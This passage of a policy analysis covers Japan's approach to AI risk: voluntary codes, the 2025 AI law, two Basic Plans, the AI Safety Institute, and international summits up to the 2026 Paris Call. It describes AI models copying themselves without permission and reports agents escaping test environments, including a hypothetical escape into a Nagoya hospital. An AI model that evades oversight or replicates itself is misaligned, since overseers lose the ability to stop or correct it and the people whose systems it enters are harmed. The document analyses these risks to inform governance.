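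If a Japanese bank buys a customer-service agent that a Tokyo software company built on an American model, the guidelines class the bank as the business user, the software company as the provider and the American company as the developer. All three have responsibilities, but testing whether the model copies itself falls mainly to the developer, the company Japanese officials have least influence over. The bank could help by asking for the developer's Hiroshima report before signing the contract. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers should favour suppliers with good reports, which would give companies a commercial reason to write them.

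A month after the guidelines came out, the government's AI Strategy Team published *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which discussed when to use binding law instead of guidelines and had a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. Japan had opened its own AI Safety Institute that February, and it passed its AI law in 2025.

### Did Japan lead on the danger, or on voluntary rules?

The case that Japan led on dangers from advanced AI rests mainly on the code. Japanese diplomats got seven governments to agree on it within about five months, and it lists self-replication among the risks developers should consider, which Japan's experts had left out of their summary that May. Support for the process also spread well beyond the G7, and by January 2026, 57 countries and one region had joined a group that backs it, according to Bogen and colleagues. A company in a country with no AI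 law may have first learned about testing for self-replication from the code.

However, the full text of the voluntary commitments that American companies made in July 2023 had already listed models' capacity to copy themselves, in similar words and between similar items, although the White House's later summary left it out. Japan, which the White House had consulted on those commitments, therefore seems to have helped an American test reach more countries. That was useful, but it is different from identifying the danger or pressing others to take it seriously.

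Japan appears to have led on voluntary rules in which loss of control was one item among many, rather than a priority. The government's domestic documents from before the negotiations, the 2019 principles and the 2023 summary, did not mention it, and the OECD's later questionnaire covers the autonomy and control of agents only in general terms. If loss of control had been a Japanese priority, it would probably have appeared explicitly in at least one of these.

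Voluntary rules may have been a reasonable choice. The European Union was preparing a binding law while the United States preferred to work with companies, so a binding text would have taken much longer and might have failed. G7 leaders also presented the code as something to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, so it is unfair to judge Japan only by the code's lack of penalties, though the code did need a successor.

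### The five questions

Japan's experts and officials mostly named present harms, and they left the testing of dangerous models to the companies that build them.

| | Social Principles, 2019 | Tentative summary, May 2023 | Hiroshima code and reports, from 2023 | Business guidelines, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Overdependence, bias, loss of privacy, security failures | Seven risks, from data leaks to unemployment; not loss of control | Weapons and cyberattacks first; self-replication fourth of seven | Mostly ordinary business risks; the code's list for advanced AI |
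| **When** | No date | Present risks first; future ones to be identified later | No date; testing before and after release | No date |
| **Who is responsible** | Society, government and developers in general | Companies and users first, then government | Developers; the OECD collects reports | Developers, providers and business users |
| **What is compulsory** | Nothing | Nothing new; existing laws apply | Nothing | Nothing |
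| **What yields** | Regulations that impede AI | No rule; "guardrails" should also promote AI use | Developers should not release systems with unacceptable risks, but they judge this themselves | Companies decide |

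## Japan's AI law of 2025 and its two Basic Plans

Japan passed an AI law in 2025, a year after it published voluntary guidelines for business. The law requires the government to have a national AI plan. It also allows officials to investigate AI and advise companies, but they cannot fine anyone. The cabinet has approved two plans so far. In the second, from July 2026, the government takes AI agents and very capable models much more seriously than it did in the first. Neither plan mentions superintelligence, human extinction or loss of control, and in both the government worries mostly that Japan uses too little AI.

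### What the law lets officials do

The Diet passed Act No. 53 of 2025 in May of that year, and it came fully into force on 1 September, according to Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The law is meant to promote AI development, and its full name begins "Act on Promotion of Research and Development". Its reasoning, according to an outline from Foreign Press Center Japan (2025), is that AI is a foundation for economic development and matters for national security, so Japan should keep the ability to develop it and become more competitive. The law also calls for transparency and for Japanese leadership in international cooperation.

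The main provisions are:

- An AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, coordinates policy.
- Article 13 calls for guidelines on developing and using AI properly, in line with international norms.
- Article 16 has the government gather information on AI, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and give companies and the public guidance and advice.
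- Article 18 requires the AI Basic Plan.

Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the law sets no fine for refusing. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides, classes Japan's approach as "soft law" that encourages voluntary action, and contrasts it with the European Union's binding rules.

This law would put little pressure on the imaginary company in Osaka, whose agent copied itself in 6 of 200 trials. If a customer found an unauthorised copy of the agent on a spare server and told the government, officials could study the case, ask the company for its test results and advise it to suspend the agent. The company would have a duty to cooperate, and it probably would. But if it refused, officials could not use this law to fine it or to take the agent off the market. They would need another law that applied, such as the privacy law if the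 copy had leaked customers' data.

The government is willing to penalize companies under other laws. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets companies pass on personal data without consent if the recipients use it only for AI development and similar statistical work. Companies that break these conditions face a financial penalty. The AI law has no such penalty for a company that releases a model it cannot control.

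### How the plan changed in seven months

The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. The government had intended to revise the plan about once a year. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the government moved early because the technology was advancing so fast, and that officials drafted the passages on cyberattacks with models such as Claude Mythos in mind.

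Both plans divide the risks of AI into technical, social and national security risks. The examples changed a good deal between Japan's Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) and Japan's Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026):

| | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Technical risks** | Misjudgements, false statements and inappropriate outputs | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
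| **Social risks** | Bias, crime, overdependence, disinformation, environmental burdens, violations of privacy and intellectual property | Unclear responsibility and effects on employment, along with many of the earlier concerns |
| **National security risks** | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously |

Between December and July, officials' main concern shifted from what AI produces for people to read to what it does. A chatbot that misstates a stock level misleads one employee, who may notice. If an ordering agent makes the same mistake, a supplier's agent might reschedule a factory and a haulier's agent might cancel the lorries before anyone checks. People would then have lost track of a process they were supposed to be supervising, although this is not loss of control in the usual sense, because none of the agents would be resisting anybody.

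The reason for dealing with risk changed too. In the first plan, the government wanted to "dispel public anxiety" so that more people would try AI. This treats risk mostly as an obstacle to adoption, part of which the government could remove by reassuring the public. In the second plan, officials describe the risks themselves as "considerably more complex and serious" since the arrival of AI agents.

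### Agents and "highly capable frontier AI"

The second Basic Plan uses the term "agentic AI" to mean systems that repeatedly make a plan, carry it out, check the result and revise it. It calls for ministries, hospitals, banks, the police and the armed forces to use such systems, and describes the way Japan introduces them as a matter of national strength. About 180,000 government employees already have access to GENAI, an official AI service to which the government intends to add agents.

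The plan also calls for rules on how public bodies introduce agents, and for people to keep responsibility for decisions. A footnote lists three arrangements that experts are discussing: a person can take part in each task, design and monitor the process while AI does the work, or direct AI as a tool and keep the initiative. The plan does not specify which to use. The choice matters a lot because a clerk who approves every payment can stop a wrong one, while a supervisor watching 500 agents may not learn about it until the next morning.

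The introduction's list of recent advances includes "AI creating AI", which it says has become possible through AI that writes software. The item appears between image recognition and robots. The White House committee of 2016 had described AI designing better AI as the route by which humans might lose control of machines. The Japanese cabinet presents an early form of this as a sign of progress and does not discuss where it might lead.

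The phrase "highly capable frontier AI" appears throughout the second plan's chapter on governance. The Japanese term simply means "high-performance AI", and the plan does not define it, so nobody can tell exactly which models count. The government intends to:

- have Japan AISI evaluate such models, with the aim of preventing events that threaten national security;
- develop technical standards that build "control functions" into the design of AI models, and evaluate models against them;
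- collect and share information about AI incidents, including during a crisis;
- lead international discussions on governing these models.

The control functions are the most relevant to loss of control. If the standards required operators to be able to stop an agent even when it had a reason to continue, they would directly address part of the problem. But the plan sets no deadline for the standards, does not specify what they should cover, and has no rule for a model that fails.

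The cabinet also promised to keep the AI law itself under "proactive and continuous" review because of the risks from frontier models. Japan could therefore add compulsory testing later without abandoning its stated policy. However, the same plan also requires a fundamental review of AI rules to speed up the use of AI. Ministries will review the same laws with both aims in mind, and the plan doesn't specify which should take priority. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) provides for annual updates to the plan, but there is no date for a decision on amending the law.

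### Project YATA-Shield

Cyberattacks are the only danger to which the second plan responds in detail. In May 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the search for software flaws a "race against time" (Jiji Press, *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*, 2026). That month the government issued a package of cybersecurity measures, which MLex described as a response to Anthropic's Mythos and other frontier models (*Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). In early June the government and several Japanese financial institutions gained access to Mythos (Asia News Network, *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence*, 2026).

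The second plan builds on a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. Officials are to warn infrastructure operators and software vendors, try out defences in finance before extending them to other fields, and train specialists. They will use frontier models to search important government systems for flaws, and Japan AISI will assess how good different models are at cyber operations. Twelve ministries and agencies share the work, with the Cabinet Secretariat in the lead.

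This programme is sensible and closely resembles what the White House was doing at the time. It has the same limit, because officials want powerful models to search the government's most important systems but do not discuss what to do if a model itself is the threat.

### What the plans leave out

The official English translations of the two plans contain the following numbers of mentions:

| Term | First plan | Second plan |
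| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial general intelligence, AGI or general AI | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| "Control", in any sense | 1 | 6 |
| "Cyberattacks" | 2 | 5 |
| "Labor shortages" | 2 | 3 |

The first plan uses the word "control" once, in reference to disinformation. The second plan repeats that use and adds five more. Two are about building control functions into AI, one is about guardrails, one is about control and management as part of a country's ability to use AI, and one is about people using AI as a tool. None of the uses in either plan refers to AI escaping control.

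The chapters on risk and governance in the Japanese draft of 10 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, don't use the equivalent terms either, so translation does not explain the gap. The Japanese word for "general-purpose", which is also part of the usual term for AGI, appears in a footnote about staff who adapt AI to particular workplaces instead of supplying generic products.

Counting words is a crude method because a government could prepare well for loss of control under another name, and standards for control functions might be a modest start. Japanese officials have also considered very advanced AI, despite the counts of zero. A roadmap for Japan AISI that runs to fiscal 2028 lists the implementation of both AI agents and "AGI". In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office recorded an opinion from a government working group that models would not soon reach anything like AGI and that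 the extremely rapid progress of recent years would not continue.

That opinion was part of an argument for investing in specialised systems instead of competing with much richer countries on general models. It may be good investment advice, but as a forecast it fits poorly with the second plan, which stated three months later that the situation had "once again changed significantly" within half a year.

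Officials had encountered the idea of AGI while preparing their policy, so they probably left it out of the plan deliberately. They may have thought it too distant or too speculative, or feared that mentioning it would put people off using AI. The plan assigns tasks to each ministry, but none of those tasks is to prepare for AI that people cannot control.

The second plan promises to re-examine the human-centred principles of 2019, and this review is the obvious place to add existential risk. The principles treated AI as a tool, but the plan describes AI as now becoming an "entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution". If that is true, the principles will need some revision.

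### Why the government wants more AI

Japan has unusually strong economic reasons to promote AI. The plans cite a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, and the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) gives figures for all three. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about 15 million in thirty years, or roughly a fifth. Companies' capital investment has stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen a year over the same period. Real wages per person have risen about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States.

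The same slides include an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers. If that is roughly right, AI could make up for most of the workers that the regions have lost. For a care home that cannot find night staff, a machine that can lift a patient is much more useful than a warning about 2040. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) describes the resulting policy of intensive support for specialised AI in fields such as drug development and police work.

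Yet Japanese people and companies have been slow to adopt AI. *AISIへの期待* (Saito 2026), a presentation by a Cabinet Office official, compares survey results from 2024. In Japan, 27% of individuals used generative AI, against 60% in Germany, 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Among companies, 55% used it at work in Japan, against at least 90% in each of the other three countries. Private investment in AI that year was $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. The second Basic Plan acknowledges that the gaps in use and investment widened up to 2025.

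The other main worry is dependence on foreign suppliers, which is the loss of control that Japanese officials most clearly fear. The *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) of the Liberal Democratic Party, the main ruling party, discusses how Japan can build a nation whose chips, computing power, data and electricity are "not in the hands of other countries". The government released its draft of the second plan a month later, while US export controls were keeping two Anthropic models off the market. The final text calls for "AI Sovereignty", the ability to choose and keep running AI without relying too heavily on one country or company.

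These are good reasons to spread AI through hospitals, factories and town halls, but much weaker reasons to avoid compulsory tests of frontier models. Few frontier models come from Japan, and the tests would not apply to a hospital's scheduling software. A better objection is that an American company facing Japanese tests might launch its model late in Japan or not at all, which would widen the gap the government is trying to close. Japan could reduce that risk by accepting test results from the United States or Britain, but it would need enough expertise to judge their quality.

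### Japan AISI

That expertise is supposed to come from Japan AISI. The government set it up in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, after Britain and the United States announced similar institutes. Its head, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. Thirteen ministries and agencies and five research and technical organisations take part in it.

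The Japan AI Safety Institute defines AI safety broadly, as a human-centred state in which developers and users maintain safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic harm. It could include an AI that escapes its operators' control but does not single that out. Most of the institute's work consists of practical guides on subjects such as red-teaming, data quality and responding to AI incidents.

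The institute has also taken part in joint testing exercises with its foreign counterparts, including one on how to evaluate models in different languages, and in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore in January 2026. In September 2025 it released a free tool for companies to check their own systems. The following month it signed an agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on evaluating models and share their findings.

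In slides from April 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute lacked the staff, budget and research capacity to build adequate evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and that in practice it produced only guides for companies. It relied on the work of national laboratories and had begun to hire private firms. It did not check models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer people's opinions, or hidden back doors. Governments seldom describe their own shortcomings so plainly, and this frankness makes the promises of expansion more believable.

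Those promises are large compared with the institute's present size:

| | Staff | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Early 2026** | About 30, some of them part-time | 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget |
| **Next step** | 60, during fiscal 2026 | 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget |
| **By fiscal 2028** | 100 | Not settled |
| **Prime minister's goal** | 200, as in Britain; no date | Not settled |

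The new money is 23 times the earlier sum, but only about 2% of the more than 400 billion yen the government set aside for AI in the same economic package, and less than half of the British institute's initial budget. Recruitment may be harder than funding. The first plan called for doubling the staff "immediately", but three months later the institute still had about 30 people, which it blames on a worldwide shortage of specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay. Officials have asked other ministries to lend it 13 people. They are also working to raise salaries and change the law to give the Cabinet Office joint charge of the institute, according to the office's slides.

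A larger institute might not study loss of control. The roadmap to fiscal 2028 lists deepfakes, copyright infringement and the manufacture of chemical and biological weapons as examples of what to evaluate. Testers would begin with new products from companies that have signed agreements and later test agents and robots. Because the main concern is misuse, they would learn little about what a model might do unsupervised. Six days before the cabinet approved the second plan, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still described its role as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe use of AI.

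### Who is asking for more

Some of the pressure for a stronger institute came from within the Liberal Democratic Party. In December 2025 one of its committees urged the government to make Japan AISI a body that AI developers around the world would ask to evaluate their frontier models before release. The committee asked for 60 people as a first step, with every ministry sending staff and salaries set above the civil service scale. On the same day, Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people.

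Pre-release evaluation of frontier models would be a big change for Japan and would give the institute roughly the same role as CAISI. But it would depend on developers' willingness to ask for it. OpenAI and Google have an obvious reason to cooperate with the American government, which can restrict their exports, and less reason to send an unreleased model to Tokyo. The size of the Japanese market and the government's role as a large customer give them some incentive to cooperate.

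The party's white paper of May 2026 goes further than either Basic Plan in describing how much AI might change. It quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, who said in an interview for the paper that an "enormous transformation" of human society is only beginning. The paper concludes that Japan must redesign its institutions around AI. It also argues that "safety cannot be secured by regulation alone" and proposes combining rules with technical controls and better public understanding, an approach that the cabinet adopted two months later. Its opening chapters discuss unemployment, regional inequality and dependence on foreign technology as drawbacks of the transformation, but not the possibility that AI might escape human control.

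The politicians who want more attention paid to advanced AI are largely the same ones who fear falling behind. The white paper calls for AI to spread quickly, broadly and safely, and warns that this will decide "the rise and fall of nations". That goal is a reason to invest in testing, since one bad accident with an AI agent in a hospital could set back adoption for years. But it also encourages officials to focus on accidents that would soon embarrass the programme and to leave more distant dangers to someone else.

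The government released its draft of the second plan on 19 June and gave the public less than a week to comment, which left little time for anyone to ask that it say more about that danger. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that this was far too short for a plan with such wide effects and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the guidelines of December 2025.

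### The five questions

The second plan goes further than the first in naming dangers and assigning responsibility for them. It adds no compulsion, because both plans depend on a law without fines. Both promise innovation and safety together. The English versions say Japan will "thoroughly promote innovation while mitigating risks", but the Japanese draft of the second plan gives the two aims more equal weight.

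| | AI law, 2025 | First Basic Plan, December 2025 | Second Basic Plan, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Harm to people's rights and interests | False outputs, social harms and cyberattacks | Chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility, job losses and autonomous cyberattacks; not loss of control |
| **When** | No date | Present risks | Present and growing risks; no date for anything beyond them |
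| **Who is responsible** | The AI Strategic Headquarters | The Cabinet Office and other ministries; Japan AISI for evaluation | The same, with the Cabinet Secretariat in charge of cyber defence |
| **What is compulsory** | A plan, for the government; a duty to cooperate, without fines, for companies | Tasks for ministries; nothing new for developers | Tasks for ministries; no testing duty for developers, but a promise to review the law |
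| **What yields** | Not settled | Not settled; the stated goal is the "most AI-friendly country in the world" | Not settled; ministries must review the same rules both to limit risk and to speed adoption |

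## International meetings: what each government signed and refused

Neither of Japan's Basic Plans mentions loss of control, but in November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described it to other leaders as a new security challenge. Officials often go further at international meetings than in their own plans, partly because there is no penalty for breaking a summit declaration. Japan appears to have signed every major summit declaration on AI since 2023. The United States signed those that President Biden's officials negotiated. President Trump's officials have signed only one, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

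### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

The United States, Japan and China were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in November 2023. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and attributed part of the risk to unintended problems of control. The declaration does not mention extinction, and it commits governments to little beyond research, cooperation and further meetings.

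The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two statements. The leaders' declaration was general and had only 11 signatories, including the European Union, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A day later, ministers from a larger group of countries signed a more specific text. Its list of severe risks includes a model evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The United States and Japan signed both statements, and China signed neither.

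Sixteen AI developers, none of them Japanese, also made voluntary promises in Seoul. According to CFG, a European think tank, they agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. They also agreed to set limits on severe risk, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. The last promise puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, although each company chose its own limits. CFG wanted governments to agree on concrete steps at the next summit, and argued that international risk thresholds could work for AI as they do in other dangerous industries.

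France renamed the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and focused it on innovation and investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city to discuss security threats.

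The Paris summit's closing statement has one paragraph on trust and safety, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft before the summit and quoted a campaigner, Miotti, who complained that the draft ignored superintelligence while the heads of AI companies admitted that the technology could end all life on Earth. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries signed the final version. China and Japan signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

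At the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on skills, access to AI, energy and trustworthy systems. It has no passage on catastrophic harm or loss of control. This time both the United States and Japan signed. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

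### Vance's speech and the first refusal

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He added, however, that not all safety concerns would disappear.

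Vance's warning about large companies is reasonable, but it is a reason to examine each proposed rule, and he said little about which rules would be worth keeping. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that putting growth before safety would sound ludicrous in healthcare or aviation, and noted that thousands of people died on the roads before seat belts became compulsory. The seat-belt comparison is too generous to Vance's position on existential risk, because governments could still pass a law after the road deaths, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave no such chance.

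The speech is better evidence of the administration's priorities than its refusal to sign. The United States gave no immediate explanation for refusing, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The statement didn't mention loss of control, so that can hardly have been the reason. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement did too little on national security and global governance of AI.

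### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France convened a meeting of the United Nations Security Council and invited the heads of leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He asked governments to put aside their differences, saying that no leader, company or nation could manage the problem alone.

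Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for international cooperation. He said democratic processes and accountable governments should shape the most important decisions, which laboratories in San Francisco should not make alone. The researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent".

These requests sounded sincere but were vague. A government could agree with everything Amodei and Altman said and still not know whether to license models, limit training runs or sign a treaty. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more specific. He said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safety limits can therefore hamper the people responding to an escape, which governments should know before they write rules about such limits.

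Trump had given the American position to the General Assembly the day before. He rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said that the government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice and that the United States would keep its lead over China. Japan had no seat on the council in 2026, and Takaichi made her clearest statement on the subject at the French meeting in November.

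### What the Paris Call contains

Between these meetings, both governments also discussed AI in the G7. At the June summit in Evian, leaders had a working lunch on the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. On 20 October, G7 digital ministers discussed the security of frontier AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the resulting statement includes a high-level expert group as an option. The statement is weak evidence of what either Washington or Tokyo would accept, because it was a chair's statement, which does not need every member's signature.

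President Emmanuel Macron then brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and the rest by video. He wanted independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Less than two years earlier, the French government had given risk only a minor place at its own summit.

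The closing document, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names loss of control outright. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text, which sets out three commitments:

1. **A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.** It should focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". Signatories agreed to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive, in a standard format.
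2. **Responsibility for everyone involved.** Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Policymakers recognised that the law should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.
3. **Warnings and reports.** Signatories want to share timely information on serious "AI control incidents". Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

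The shutdown promise covers anything that happens during structured testing, which the House shutdown bill excludes. But like Senator Kennedy's button, it would not affect copies on other people's servers.

The second commitment also requires strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Its effect depends on whether a country has such standards. Japan has not yet set any for frontier models, and its AI law has no fines, so a developer there could comply strictly without changing its practices.

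The French Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in Paris, said the Paris Call lacked force (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Call sets no shared limit on risk. It requires developers to be able to stop a model, but no test result obliges them to stop it. It is weaker on that point than the companies' promises in Seoul.

### Who signed, and whether Japan did

Several news reports counted six signatory countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States had not signed, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta had not signed either. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Takaichi had asked for more AI safety but had not signed.

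The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, names nine countries, the original six plus Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The six-country list dates from the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives that list with a note that the statement remained open to new endorsements and was being updated. Japan therefore probably signed a little late, and the reports that it had refused relied on the earlier list.

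Some doubt remains because the Dutch list gives Monday 9 November as the signing date for all nine, which does not fit a late signature. It also leaves out Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that appears on the Canadian list, so at least one of the two lists contains a mistake or an unexplained change. But a government's own list is better evidence than a news report, and it would be odd to add three countries by accident.

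Any explanation for a delay is speculative. Ministries in Tokyo may have needed time to approve the text. They may also have hesitated to sign something the United States had not, or worried about how the text's requirement of strict compliance would fit with a Japanese law that has no penalties. An ordinary administrative delay is more plausible because the British government, which started the AI safety summits, was also missing from the first list.

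Takaichi's own remarks went beyond her government's plans. According to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that advanced AI was creating new security challenges, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that international cooperation was essential because the effects cross borders. She also wanted further talks on encouraging innovation while dealing with risk, and said that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon.

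Four months earlier, when her ministers settled the draft of the second Basic Plan, she had named only one new risk, misuse in areas such as cyberattacks. Japan's Cabinet Office records that she also told the minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, to start arranging the summit at that time. She may have added loss of control in November because of the summer's escapes from test environments, or only because it was the subject of the French meeting. The agenda of a summit in Japan would be better evidence of her concern about it, since the host has a large say in what is discussed.

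### An escape across a border

Suppose a model escapes from a test in California and enters the computers of a hospital in Nagoya. OpenAI has signed the Paris Call, so if it built the model, it should already have a way to shut the model down. The company has also agreed that sharing timely information about such incidents is valuable, which gives the hospital some reason to expect a warning.

Even that promise is weak, because the Paris Call's signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Unlike Senator Warner's bill, the Paris Call sets no deadline for reports.

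The hospital is worse off if Google built the model, because Google signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, and the accord does not require companies to tell outsiders about an escape. Japanese officials could ask the US government for help, but it has not promised to share such information under the Paris Call either. How much Japan's signature protects the country therefore depends mainly on whether American developers and the US government also sign.

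### The American position in official statements

The White House does not appear to have explained why it stayed out of the Paris Call, but the decision is consistent with its earlier statements. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, or for letting Chinese companies shape their standards. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump repeated the point in his speech a year later.

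This objection concerns who would govern AI more than any particular safety measure. The Paris Call creates no international regulator, and the standards it mentions would come from national authorities, so an American official could have signed it without accepting any central control. CAISI has belonged, with Japan AISI, to the international testing network that the Paris Call would build on. The administration seems willing to cooperate on technical work but unwilling to sign documents that might lead to outside limits on American companies.

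A week after the French meeting, the United States, Japan, Britain and others moved together to strengthen the security of AI supply chains, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

### The talks between the United States and China

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, the same month that Trump was reported to have ruled out working with China on AI safety. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), which summarises a report by India Narrative. Official talks on AI, on hold since 2024, had resumed in May.

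The earlier talks led Biden and Xi to agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended this three years earlier. The agreement covers only one use of AI and includes no way to verify compliance.

No agenda or results of the new dialogue appear to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the dialogue covers loss of control. Its name suggests that it might, but if the word has its new official American meaning, the dialogue could be about chips, trade or military drones.

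The incident channel could help with loss of control even if it was designed for something else. If an escaped Chinese model began probing an American power company, officials in Washington might mistake it for an attack by Beijing. Chinese officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and how to stop the model. But the Americans would have to believe them, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

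### Can any country slow down alone?

The main argument for these meetings is that no country can deal with the danger by itself. A country that slows down bears the whole burden, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. If its rivals carry on, it may lose its lead and still face a dangerous system built by someone else. CeSIA (2025), the same French centre, argued that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders when it promoted a call for international "red lines" (forbidden uses and behaviours). Supporters of that call wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, but the Paris Call contains no red lines.

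The argument is much stronger for Japan than for the United States, because a Japanese pause would barely change how soon anyone builds superintelligence, while an American rule would cover most of the leading developers. If Trump's estimate of the American lead over China is right, the United States has time for testing without any other country's agreement, but China would have to agree to a slowdown lasting several years.

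Opponents of such agreements reply that nobody could verify them. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre running a chatbot looks much the same from above as one training a superintelligent system, and model weights fit on portable drives. Opponents argue that an agreement could therefore be worse than none, because a government that kept its word might lose to one that cheated.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A cluster that performs 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the figure in Biden's order, needs about 100,000 chips if each performs 10<sup>15</sup>. It uses as much electricity as a small city, and only a few companies can make the chips. Japan could matter here because its companies supply equipment and materials that chipmakers need. Inspectors could count chips and compare a company's records with its power use. But better methods keep reducing the number of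 chips needed to train a dangerous model, and inspectors might learn trade secrets.

Verification also need not be perfect. Suppose that successful cheating would be worth *G* to a government, that being caught would cost it *L*, and that inspectors would catch it with probability *d*. Cheating is a bad bet if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *G*, or *d* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

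If *G* is 10 and *L* is 20, inspectors need to catch only a third of cheats. If secretly building superintelligence would bring world dominance, *G* might be 500, and inspectors would need to catch 96%. No inspection system for AI is likely to catch that many soon.

But a government would put *G* at 500 only if it expected to control what it built. If it thought the system would probably escape, it would expect winning in secret to be a disaster for itself too, and would make *G* small or even negative. The dispute over verification is therefore partly about loss of control. A government that feared losing control would find agreements easier to trust, because it would expect a well-informed rival to fear the same thing.

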